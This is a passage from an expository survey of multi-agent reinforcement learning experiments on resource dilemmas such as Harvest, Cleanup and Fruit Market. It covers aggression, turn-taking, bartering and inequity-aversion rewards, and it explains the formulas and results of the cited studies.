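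In another version, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out, and harvest there without exhausting the apples. It collected more than any of the others, and they stripped most of the remaining area. Attacking made its restraint in harvesting worthwhile, because an apple left to regrow inside the territory would probably go to that agent, whereas any of the eleven others might take one left outside.

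Walls made it easier for agents to keep others away from the apples. When Perolat and colleagues gave all twelve agents beams and divided the map into rooms with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a room could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up on one such map, but never did on another where one room had faster-growing apples. An early start gave no lasting advantage on maps with extra entrances or no walls.

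The incentives changed during training too. Perolat and colleagues estimated the payoffs for agents that tag and agents that don't, with different numbers of each. By episode 3,000, an agent earned more by tagging, no matter how many others tagged. The group did best with seven agents that did not tag, but each of those seven could have gained by starting to tag. The peaceful behavior of the first 900 episodes had depended on plentiful apples, and it ended when the agents became good enough at harvesting to make apples scarce.

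### Repeating the commons experiment

Later experiments have reproduced the collapse more reliably than the recovery. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, trained selfish agents in a game with the same kind of time-out beam. The group trained with deep Q-learning, the method Perolat and colleagues used, collapsed and later recovered, although this was a single run. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), now a more common method, over-harvested and never recovered, even with longer training and different settings.

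Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the experience the agents learn from. Deep Q-learning keeps a large store of old steps, some from when the map was still full of apples, while PPO learns only from recent steps. Once every agent is stripping patches, recent experience contains little except bare ground, so an agent sees few examples showing that waiting brings more reward. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the PPO agents a store of old experience.

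They also describe the recovery as a shift to more sustainable harvesting that balances immediate reward against preserving the apples. This description is too generous, because agents in the original experiment mostly failed to make the shift when they had no beam to tag each other with. PPO's failure is therefore ambiguous evidence about competition, since agents that stay in the collapsed state harvest too much but have not necessarily learned to drive each other away.

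*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which also used selfish agents as a baseline, reports the same rise and fall. The total harvest of these independently trained agents climbed quickly to a peak, then dropped and settled well below it. By the end of a game, hardly any apples were left. The agents' scores were nearly equal, so no single agent had taken over the map as the lone tagger did.

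Group size makes a large difference. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), groups of two, three or four agents kept up good harvests in all five training runs, while groups of five, six or seven collapsed. If all harvest equally, an agent in a pair bears half the loss from the slower regrowth it causes, while an agent in a group of seven bears only a seventh. The small groups are the best example here of selfish agents harvesting with restraint alongside others. Their restraint also fits the result for the twelve agents with beams, where time-outs reduced the number of agents harvesting at once.

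Selfish agents trained with PPO did badly in all three versions of Harvest that Guo and colleagues tested. The table compares the selfish agents' scores in two of these versions with those of agents trained on the group's total reward.

| | Selfish reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Return, open map | 67 | 420 |
| Return, map with two single-entrance rooms | 71 | 338 |
| Apples left, open map | 0.9 | 23.7 |
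| Apples left, map with two single-entrance rooms | 1.7 | 17.6 |

The map with rooms was designed to let an agent guard an entrance with its beam. The selfish agents scored barely more there than on the open map and left almost no apples, which suggests they did not learn to hold a room and preserve its apples. The most likely reason is a lack of skill, since Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to do this on similar maps with a different learning method.

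Guo and colleagues also compared the payoffs of restrained and over-harvesting policies in Harvest. An agent did better by holding back if all the others held back, but worse if some of them did not. In the terms introduced earlier, the game had fear without greed, like the Stag Hunt. On the open map, a single over-harvesting agent was enough to hurt the others badly. A group can therefore strip the map even if no agent would gain from being the only one to over-harvest. However, the over-harvesting policies came from groups in which everyone over-harvested, so those agents never had the chance to learn how to exploit restrained neighbors. An agent trained among restrained neighbors might learn to do so.

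### Agents that stop fining each other

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 30 selfish agents, drawing five at a time to play together. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. In both games they had the fining beam, which took 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

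Early in training the agents fired so often that their scores were negative. They soon learned to stop, and their scores rose, but they did not learn to cooperate. In HarvestPatch the selfish groups ended with an average total of 588, compared with 1,553 for groups whose added reward made them care only about others' scores. Rewards were fairly evenly spread, with an equality of 0.90, so the low total did not come from a few agents dominating the rest. In Cleanup the selfish groups finished at −9.9, compared with 564 for the groups that cared only about others' scores.

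A total below zero in Cleanup means that agents still fired sometimes, since nothing else in the game takes points away. The firing could have been rare, because one hit costs the group 51 points. A group that collected no apples would average −9.9 with about one hit every five episodes.

The early fall in firing can be explained by how the agents were trained. Firing loses the attacker 1 point, and even that small loss was enough to make the agents stop because a hit gained them nothing. The 50-point loss from a hit falls on the target, and each agent learns only from its own score. Unless firing makes others fire back, an agent that stops firing is hit just as often as before and saves only the 1 point. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the agents learned to make peace because fights hurt everyone.

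More recent work supports this reading. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven agents in Harvest with the same fine and fee. Selfish agents trained with PPO over-harvested. Compared with them, the most successful group without access to others' rewards collected twice as much in total and ate its apples four times as late on average. But when Mohamed and colleagues added a penalty for unequal scores and let agents see each other's rewards, the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The firing shows that agents can learn to use a fining beam when they have a reason to.

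McKee and colleagues' results also show that agents can learn not to attack without learning not to over-harvest. Their selfish agents held back only from attacking. The mature group in Perolat and colleagues' experiment preserved the apples, but did so through attacks.

### What greater capability would change

The table matches each result to the reason that best explains it. Some matches are less certain than others, because none of these experiments was designed to tell the four reasons apart.

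| Reason for not attacking | Where it best explains the result | Likely effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | Gathering with very plentiful apples; the first phase of the commons game | Lasts only while the agents cannot use up the supply |
| Lack of skill | Gathering with smaller networks; selfish PPO agents in Harvest with rooms | Disappears |
| Cost | Gathering with short time-outs, impatient agents or targets that dodge well; fining beams | Shrinks if aim improves faster than dodging; a fixed fee remains |
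| Retaliation | None of these results | Untested |

Restraint seems safest when agents have nothing to gain by attacking, since even patient agents with good aim then have no reason to attack, but it depends on how much the agents can consume. In Gathering, apples were abundant only relative to how fast one agent could collect them, and an agent twice as fast might find them scarce on the same map. Something similar happened on the commons, where agents stopped tagging while apples were plentiful, became better at harvesting, and resumed tagging after they had made apples scarce. More capable agents might also find ways to increase the supply, but the apple games leave little room for that because an agent cannot plant a new patch or trade for apples elsewhere.

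A penalty for attacking can restrain a capable agent if the penalty does not depend on skill. An attack that takes a clumsy agent 10 steps might take a better one only 3, but a penalty of 1 point per shot stays the same. It restrains an agent only if the shot brings in less than 1 point, and a capable agent may find more profitable uses for shooting, such as scaring others away from a rich patch. Targets improve as well, as the effect of a larger store of experience in Gathering illustrates. If all agents become better at dodging, attacking may stay unprofitable however good their aim.

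Retaliation is the hardest to judge, because the early experiments gave it little chance to work. The agents in Gathering and in Perolat and colleagues' commons acted only on their current view of their surroundings and had no memory of earlier steps, so they could shoot back at a rival in view but could not answer an attack later. On the commons, an agent's eleven rivals also looked the same, so it could not tell which of them had shot it. People and animals often avoid fights with those known to hit back, but agents that cannot recognize or remember an attacker cannot build such a reputation.

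## Turn-taking and trade between selfish agents

An agent that never attacks can still take every apple it reaches first. Sharing a resource that only one agent can use at a time requires each agent to hold back sometimes, and trading requires an agent to give up something it could have eaten. Selfish agents have learned to do both, though the rules of the game usually made this much easier.

### A game in which alternating pays

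Turn-taking means that agents alternate in using a resource, so that each gets its share within a short, regular cycle. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "perfect alternation" for the strictest form, in which each of n agents gets the prize exactly once in every n consecutive rounds. If a coin toss decides each round between two agents, each will also get about half the prizes in the long run, but one will often win several times in a row.

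*How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005) uses a driving game that shows why the difference matters. Each day, two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road. The table gives one driver's payoff.

| | Other takes freeway | Other takes side road |
|---|---|---|
| Takes freeway | 0 | 300 |
| Takes side road | −100 | −200 |

The freeway gives a driver a higher daily payoff whatever the other driver does, so two drivers who think only about today both take it and get 0. A driver who always leaves the freeway to the other gets −100 a day if the other always takes it. If they alternate, each gets 300 one day and −100 the next, an average of 100. Choosing at random can also give them equal payoffs in the long run, but much lower ones. If each tosses a coin, they average 0. The best they can average with independent random choices is 25, by each taking the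 freeway three-quarters of the time.

Alternating is in a driver's own interest if the other driver would respond to a missed turn by never yielding again. Yielding lowers a driver's payoff by 100 today and raises it by 300 tomorrow, so it is worthwhile for any discount factor above 1/3. But the drivers can also get stuck both taking the freeway, since neither gains by being the only one to yield. The folk theorem of game theory guarantees many stable outcomes in endlessly repeated games, but, as *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) points out, it doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

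### Learning to alternate

Helbing and colleagues had 24 pairs of people play this game for at least 300 rounds and paid them a small amount for each point. Most crowded onto the freeway at first, and 17 pairs eventually settled into alternating. They had some help from the instructions, which mentioned that both players could average 100 points by varying their decisions.

Most players discovered alternation by accident, when both happened to switch roads at the same time in opposite directions. If two players change roads in fractions r₁ and r₂ of the rounds, the first such switch should take about 2/(r₁r₂) rounds. That is 50 rounds if each player changes roads in one round out of five. For four players who change roads that often, it is about 1,700 rounds.

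The researchers then reproduced the shift to alternation with a simple reinforcement-learning model. Each simulated driver had a rule for what to do after each outcome and reversed the rule if the driver's payoff since the last similar situation was below its recent average. Drivers also occasionally reversed rules at random. Without these random changes, they never learned to alternate.

The drivers learned from their own payoffs, with no added reward for fairness. However, Helbing and colleagues supplied the average payoff that was best for the pair, which was 100. They made a driver's random changes rarer as the driver's average approached that figure and stopped them when it got there.

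The same model learned two kinds of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When mutual cooperation gave a higher payoff than taking turns to exploit each other, the agents learned to cooperate at the same time. When the researchers raised the temptation payoff from 100 to 500, the agents learned to take turns exploiting each other. The second game doesn't meet the condition 2R > T + S in the definition of a social dilemma. An observer who saw only one round of the turn-taking would count the winner as a defector.

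Agents with a more standard learning method needed far more experience. *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) used a game with two reward spots, one worth more than the other, in which two agents that choose the same spot get nothing. The agents used Q-learning, as Leibo and colleagues' agents did, and could remember only the previous outcome. An agent that always yields still earns the smaller reward, whereas it would earn nothing in a collision, so it has less reason to stop yielding than a driver who loses 100 points each day.

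In the version where agents commit to a spot at the start, selfish agents could always learn to take turns under three conditions:

- a discount factor above 0.995;
- a learning rate below 0.5, so that no single result changed an agent's reward estimates too much;
- more than 100,000 episodes.

People needed about 25 rounds in an earlier experiment with the same game, despite a lifetime of experience with taking turns. The researchers called their figures for selfish agents work in progress. In a second version of the game, agents could change direction on the way. People take turns more often in this version, but the selfish agents learned to switch back and forth without ever committing to a direction.

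Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then added a penalty for receiving less than the other agent, which they called loss aversion:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha \max(0,\; s_j - s_i)$$

Here rᵢ is agent i's reward in the current round, sᵢ and sⱼ are the two agents' totals over the last two rounds, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the spots give rewards of 3 and 2, and α is 0.5. An agent that always gets 2 has a two-round total of 4 against its partner's 6, so it loses 1 point and is left with a reward of 1. Two agents that alternate each have a total of 5 and lose nothing.

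With α at 0.5, the agents came to share the better spot equally in both versions of the game, within 10,000 episodes and with a discount factor of only 0.9. But the penalty is an intrinsic reward, so these agents were no longer selfish in the strict sense. A two-round total also exactly suits two agents taking turns, and the researchers reported that using two rounds was important for their results.

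### Why fairness scores can mislead

The evidence for turn-taking in that study is a fairness score, the smaller number of wins divided by the larger. Agents that alternate score 1, but so do agents if one wins the first 500 rounds and the other wins the next 500. The researchers assigned a score of 1 when neither agent ever won the larger reward, so two agents that always collided would also score 1.

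Papadopoulos and colleagues designed measures that take the order of wins into account. They tested them in the Honey-Jar Game, where agents race to a jar by stepping forward or waiting. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The main measure scores every run of n consecutive episodes, where n is the number of agents, and averages the results. The score for one run is

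$$\beta = \left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}(n-Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}$$

where f is the number of different agents that reached the jar, τ is the total number of arrivals, and Y_ℓ is the number of agents that arrived in episode ℓ. The first factor falls when the same agents keep arriving, and the second falls when agents collide. With two agents, the score is 1 if they win one episode each, 0.25 if one wins both, and 0 if they collide twice.

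Agents trained by Q-learning took turns less well than agents that moved at random. The trained agents in the table could see who had won the previous episode, which is enough information to follow a fixed rotation.

| Agents | Training episodes | Score of learners | Score of random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4,721 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 31,839 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 385,281 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

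If one of five agents won every episode, the score would be 0.04, so the five learners did only slightly better than a monopoly. Yet their fairness score, which compared the lowest and highest total rewards, was 0.96. Either long winning streaks by different agents or repeated collisions that give everyone similar small rewards can produce this combination. The fairness score also excludes any agent that got no reward. Two agents playing at random score 0.97 for fairness of wins, so a high value may show only that the agents have learned nothing.

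These results don't rule out turn-taking by selfish learners. The pairs met two of the three conditions in Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's study, with a discount factor of 0.999 and a learning rate of 0.3, but they trained for only 1,000 episodes instead of more than 100,000. The two studies also used different games, and Papadopoulos and colleagues tried only one set of learning parameters. The three agents they trained with deep Q-learning did no better. Poor alternation also isn't evidence of a drive to shut others out, because agents that keep colliding get a low score too.

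### Bartering in Fruit Market

Trade gives selfish agents a more immediate reason to share, since each side gets something at once. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested agents in a grid world called Fruit Market, with five apple farmers and five banana farmers in each episode. Apple farmers harvest apples easily but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting bananas from a ripe tree. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and rewards.

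An apple farmer that swaps one apple for one banana therefore gains 7 units of reward, and so does its partner. Even at the worst exchange rate available, three of its own fruit for one of the other kind, a farmer gives up 3 units and gets 8.

The environment supplies much of what a market needs. An agent chooses from 18 preset offers, such as one apple for two bananas, and nearby agents can see its choice. When two agents within four squares of each other make compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit automatically. If several partners are available, it picks the one with the most generous offer. Neither agent can take the other's fruit without giving its own, so the absence of theft isn't evidence of restraint.

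The agents still had to learn what the offers did, which fruit to grow, how much to keep and what price to ask. They soon specialized in the fruit they could harvest easily and traded for the one they preferred. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the usual exchange became three apples for three bananas. Johanson and colleagues then trained a new population on maps with twice as many apple trees, and its usual price was three apples for two bananas. The rules did not require this, since every available price made both sides better off than eating their own crop.

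Prices did not always respond as economists would expect. When the researchers raised banana farmers' reward for eating apples to as much as five times its usual value, neither the price nor the production of apples rose, though the researchers had expected the farmers to outbid one another.

### Exchange where agents can steal

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) removed the automatic swap. Their four agents gather fruit and greens from patches in the corners of a map. Eating one kind of food brings a reward of 0.1 per step, and eating both together brings 1. At night, agents lose up to 10 points per step unless they stay near a campfire in the center. They can drop half a unit of food or pick up whatever is on their square, including food another agent dropped.

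For a long time, the agents gathered food by day and waited by the fire at night without trading. In four of the five main trials, they eventually formed two pairs that traded regularly. Each partner dropped half a unit of food, then they swapped places and picked up what the other had left. Half a unit lasts five steps, so each partner gained about 4.5 points from a successful exchange, while an agent that was cheated lost about 0.5.

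The agents stood a square apart, which gave each one time to take its food back if its partner cheated. Garbus and Pollack tested this by controlling one agent and trying to cheat the other, either by grabbing its food without leaving any or by taking back their own offer. The partner protected its food every time, so the cheater gained nothing and lost the trade. This is a simple form of reciprocity between partners that met night after night.

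The agents were less careful with outsiders. When the researchers used an agent from one pair to interfere with the other pair, they stole from seven of the eight pairs. Without this interference, the agents usually traded with their own partners and kept away from the other pair. This is closer to real restraint than anything in Fruit Market, because stealing was possible. Garbus and Pollack suggest that trading was more rewarding than trying to intercept food, though they did not test this.

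In the fifth trial, one agent gathered both foods for itself, two shared a fruit patch, and the fourth had a patch of greens to itself. The agent with the greens learned to drop some of them for one of the fruit gatherers before trading with the other. When the researchers prevented it from dropping greens for the first gatherer, that gatherer stood in the way of the trade, ready to take any fruit left on the ground.

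Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an idea from anthropology in which owners let others take food because it isn't worth defending. The behavior also appeared in three of ten further trials with unequal amounts of fruit and greens. One agent gave up food to placate another that had learned to block others' access to food. That blocking is competitive behavior, and the agent learned it without a weapon or any reward for harming others. An observer who looked only at who ended up with food might miss this and call the giving generous.

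### How much the agents learned for themselves

Both studies of trade also tested agents without some of the help. In Fruit Market, Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with actions for dropping fruit or giving it away. The agents tried these actions briefly and then stopped using them. When the researchers kept the offers but required them to match exactly, little or no trade developed in 4 of 14 settings.

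A penalty for going hungry was just as important. It led agents to carry spare food, so they could discover what the offers did. Without it, they mostly grew their favorite fruit and ate it at once, so they rarely had anything to trade. Trade also appeared without the penalty if each agent could harvest only one kind of fruit, though it took longer.

In Garbus and Pollack's game, the severe penalty for staying out at night had a similar effect. It kept agents from gathering both foods themselves and left them with idle time beside the same potential partners. Without it, agents sometimes dropped food they could never have eaten, but hardly ever got anything in return. With a weaker penalty, they stayed out to gather both foods and earned less than the agents that traded.

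Whether agents traded also depended on the learning method. Johanson and colleagues' main agents learned to trade reliably, but agents trained with an older method called A2C did not trade at all on the same map. Half of the A2C agents never did better than an agent that stood still and starved. The better learners found a peaceful way to gain that the weaker ones missed, as Leibo and colleagues' larger networks had in Wolfpack.

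The rules were thus mainly responsible for making trade profitable and easy to discover, while the agents learned to specialize, set prices and defend against cheating. Fruit Market shows that selfish agents can learn to trade when theft is impossible, but it provides little evidence about what they would do if they could steal. Garbus and Pollack's agents could steal, and some learned to trade while others, with the same reward and actions, learned to demand a share.

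## Rewards that penalise unequal outcomes

Selfish agents usually strip the apple patches in Harvest and leave the river dirty in Cleanup. Designers can counter this by adding a penalty for unequal outcomes, called inequity aversion, to each agent's reward. The penalty has led agents to clean more in Cleanup and to make apples last longer in Harvest, but in Harvest it worked mainly by giving some agents a reason to fine others. One could also object that the designers built in any restraint the penalty produces.

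### From laboratory games to apple games

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of inequity aversion in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish person would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person's utility is their own payoff minus two penalties:

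$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

Here rᵢ is player i's payoff and N is the number of players. The first sum measures how far other players are ahead of player i, and the second how far player i is ahead of them. The weight α sets the aversion to being behind (disadvantageous inequity) and β the aversion to being ahead (advantageous inequity). Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, though later evidence is mixed.

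The formula works for a game with one payoff at the end. In an apple game, agents collect rewards at different times, so comparing them at a single step reveals little about who is doing better. If two agents eat one apple each, ten steps apart, they end up equal, but the formula applied at each step would penalise both agents both times. An agent eating its first apple in 100 steps would also be penalised as much for being ahead as one that had been eating all along.

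Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced the rewards in the two penalties with a running record for each agent, called a smoothed reward:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

At each step t, the old record shrinks by the factor γλ and the new reward is added to it. The discount factor is γ, and λ is a second number between 0 and 1 that makes the record fade faster. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, which gives a factor of 0.891. With these values, an apple adds 1 to the record when an agent eats it, but only 0.32 of that remains ten steps later. The agent then trains on

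$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha B_i^t - \beta A_i^t$$

Here B is the average amount by which the other agents' records exceed agent i's, counting 0 for any agent that is not ahead. A is the average amount by which agent i's record exceeds theirs, counted in the same way. The 2018 paper misprints the second penalty, starting each comparison with agent j's record instead of agent i's.

The best results in the 2018 experiments came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose five agents have smoothed rewards of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The leader is 3 ahead of each of the others, so it loses 0.05/4 × 12 = 0.15 at that step. Each of the others is 3 behind the leader and level with the rest, so it loses 5/4 × 3 = 3.75. The leader's loss is small compared with the 1 point it gets for an apple, but it keeps losing reward at every step until its lead fades.

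### Cleaning in one game and policing in the other

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and tested the two penalties separately. Each agent could see all the others' smoothed rewards. The penalties had almost opposite effects in the two games.

| | Averse to being ahead | Averse to being behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Two of the five agents clean steadily, and the group collects many more apples | No improvement |
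| Harvest | Small improvement when all five agents have the penalty | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning the river, which makes apples grow for the others to eat. It soon learns this through trial and error. An agent that is behind can fine the leaders, but fining them does not make cleaning more rewarding.

In Harvest, agents must leave apples alone, and the penalty for being ahead does little to help them learn this because an agent's lead constantly changes with the location of the apples. The penalty for being behind works by giving an agent a reason to use its fining beam.

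Suppose the leader in the earlier example had a smoothed reward of 9 instead of 4. Each of the others would then lose 10 points per step. If one of them hits the leader, the 50-point fine lowers the leader's smoothed reward to −41, and the 1-point fee lowers the shooter's to 0. The shooter is now 1 behind each of the three remaining agents, so its penalty falls from 10 to 3.75. With the leader at 4, the penalty would have been 3.75 both before and after the hit, and the shooter would have lost 1 point for no benefit. Fining therefore benefits the shooter only when the target has a large enough lead, and the agents most likely to have one are those that over-harvest. Those agents learn to avoid the fines by eating less.

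A single agent with this penalty was enough to keep apples growing. The fines made the other four hold back, much as some agents in Perolat and colleagues' study kept others away from apples with a time-out beam. But the fines cancelled out a large share of the group's gains. Each hit took 51 points from the group's total, about as much as an agent could collect in a whole episode by carefully harvesting a patch of four apples.

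Aversion to being behind can also make an agent destructive. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed all the uneaten apples from the other room, without getting any of them. Agents averse to being behind pressed it, while selfish agents, which had nothing to gain, never did. In two other versions, the better-off agent could press a button to give the other agent apples from an outside supply or from its own room. Agents averse to being ahead pressed these buttons significantly more often than selfish agents, even when the apples came from their own room.

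### Why the penalty has to come quickly

An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its apples immediately, but the loss comes over the next several hundred steps, mixed with the effects of everything else the five agents do. Learning algorithms often misidentify which earlier action caused a later loss, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. The inequity penalty comes much sooner, because an agent starts to lose reward as soon as it gets ahead of the others. A nearby agent that is penalised for being behind also has a reason to fine it immediately.

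Hughes and colleagues tested whether this timing mattered by delaying the intrinsic reward. With the delay, the penalty for being ahead no longer improved results in Cleanup, and the penalty for being behind no longer led to effective policing in Harvest.

A delayed penalty takes the same number of points from the agent, and discounting shrinks it only slightly over short delays, so a delay should have made little difference if agents had simply been weighing apples against penalties. The delay mattered because the penalty substitutes for a consequence that comes too late for the agent to learn from.

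Selfish agents may over-harvest partly because they have trouble learning about late losses, which a better learner might overcome. Their failures may therefore be weaker evidence about competition. But trouble with learning can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that leaves apples for later may still lose them to its neighbors.

### When cooperating pays immediately

Hughes and colleagues also argue that a penalty for being ahead reduces what an agent gains by defecting instead of cooperating. A simple example shows how large the penalty must be to make cooperation the better choice even in the short term. Suppose defecting brings an agent 1 point now, cooperating brings nothing, and w is the weight on the penalty for being ahead.

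If a share s of the other agents cooperate, a defector is 1 point ahead of each of them and level with everyone else. Its payoff after the penalty is 1 − ws. A cooperator is ahead of nobody and gets 0. Cooperating is therefore better when 1 − ws < 0, or

$$s > \frac{1}{w}$$

The share of cooperators must exceed 1/w, where w is the weight. The table shows the payoffs in a group of five with w = 2.

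| Other agents who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for defecting | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Payoff for cooperating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty removes greed but leaves fear, so the group can settle into either cooperation or defection, as in the Stag Hunt. This helps explain why the penalty for being ahead works only when enough agents have it. If two of the five agents are selfish and always defect, each of the other three has at most two other cooperators, and cooperating is no better than defecting. With a weight of 1 or less, cooperating would be no better even if all the others cooperated.

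Unless an agent can fine the others, aversion to being behind pushes it further towards defection in the short term. With α = 5, a lone cooperator among four defectors would lose 5 points for being behind, a loss it could avoid by defecting too.

A weight above 1 seems to conflict with the experiments, where the best weight was only 0.05. But the two weights apply to different quantities. In the simple example, an agent pays once for its lead. In the experiments, it pays at every step until its lead fades. If it eats one apple while the others eat nothing, its penalties add up to

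$$\beta\left(1+\gamma\lambda+(\gamma\lambda)^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

With Demir and colleagues' factor of 0.891, the penalties for the lead add up to about 9 times the first one, so at a weight of 0.05 the agent loses 0.46 points in total. A factor of 0.95 would raise the total to 1 point, and a factor closer to 1 would raise it further. Whether a weight of 0.05 is above or below the threshold therefore depends on how long the record lasts. The comparison is rough, because the others keep eating and the agent can act to reduce its lead.

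### Exploitation and unequal starting points

An agent penalised only for being ahead is easy to exploit. It receives no penalty for falling behind, so it may keep cleaning while selfish co-players eat most of the apples. Hughes and colleagues note that such agents must make up a large proportion of the group to succeed in Cleanup. The right penalty also depends on the task, and the wrong one would bring no improvement in Cleanup.

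Demir and colleagues found another problem when they gave agents different rewards for the same behavior. In their version of Harvest, five agents got 0.5 points per apple and five got 1.5. Suppose all ten eat at the same rate, and the smoothed reward is 1 for each low-reward agent and 3 for each of the others. The experiment used an α of 3, so each low-reward agent loses 3/9 × 5 × 2 = 3.3 points per step, more than it gains from eating six apples, even though nobody has taken more than anyone else.

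In the experiment, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the others collected the remaining apples. An observer might take this inactivity for restraint.

As a remedy, Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's smoothed reward to the range between the lowest and highest values it had reached so far. An agent at 1 in a range from 0 to 2 and another at 3 in a range from 0 to 6 both count as 0.5, so neither receives a penalty. The researchers also gave larger penalties to agents with more influence on the game, and let agents learn about others' rewards only from those they could see. With all three changes, both kinds of agent kept harvesting, and they fired their time-out beams less than under the original penalty.

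### Caring about the total as well as the split

Even between identical agents, a penalty for inequality disappears when everyone has equally little. Two agents that strip the map at the same speed pay nothing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which came out in 2026 but carries the heading of a 2022 conference, addresses this by making agents value each other's rewards as well as equality. For two agents, the utility is

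$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here R is the discounted reward that an agent collects over the rest of the episode. R counts only future reward, so an agent is not treated as worse off just because it has been cleaning and has yet to eat. α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ sets how much the agent cares about equality. At ρ = 1, the agent values a weighted average and is indifferent to equality itself. (The paper says this happens at ρ = 0, which does not fit the formula.) Lower values of ρ favor more equal splits.

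The table shows how an agent with α = 0.3 values different ways of dividing 20 points. The Cleanup experiments used this α with ρ = 0.2.

| Own reward | Other's reward | Utility with ρ = 1 | Utility with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 3.4 |

These agents are mostly altruistic, since they weight the other agent's reward more than twice as heavily as their own. The lower ρ mainly stops them from accepting splits that leave one agent with nothing.

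Pairs of agents trained this way did much better than other pairs in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. The evenness score in the next table is 0 when one agent does all the cleaning and 1 when both do the same amount. An agent counted as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

| What agents trained on | Group reward per step | Evenness of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
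|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

Even in the selfish pairs, one agent cleaned the river in all ten runs while the other ate most of the apples. With only one co-player, a selfish agent may get enough apples from its own cleaning to make the work worthwhile, just as holding back can be worthwhile for small groups in Harvest.

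When the researchers varied the two preferences separately in Cleanup, stronger altruism led to more cleaning. Stronger fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly but barely changed the total amount of cleaning.

In Harvest, pairs with the combined preference collected 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones, though each figure comes from a single run. The selfish pairs already scored 0.99 for equality on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was almost no inequality for a penalty to correct. Altruism again accounted for most of the improvement. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 had no significant effect, and even ρ = −10 did not fully prevent the decline. Agents with the combined preference tended not to punish free riders, so their cooperation might not last if a selfish agent joined them.

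### Estimating what others receive

All these methods tell an agent what the others are earning, which it would rarely know outside a simulation. Mohamed and colleagues replaced this information with estimates based on the agent's own experience, an approach they call self-referenced social preferences. The version that worked best with inequity aversion has four steps:

1. The agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next.
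2. It applies the same prediction to another agent's observations and actions, to estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's place.
3. It keeps a smoothed record of these estimates and adds the future reward it would expect from the other agent's position.
4. It uses the result in the inequity-aversion formula in place of the other agent's true record.

The agents still need each other's observations and actions during training. Afterwards, each one acts only on what it observes itself.

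The researchers compared this method with the original 2018 penalty, which uses true rewards. The table gives the average total reward per episode in Cleanup.

| Group size | Selfish agents | Penalty using true rewards | Penalty using estimates and expected future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 | 820 | 664 |
| 5 | 248 | 964 | 1,353 |
| 7 | 313 | 345 | 1,006 |

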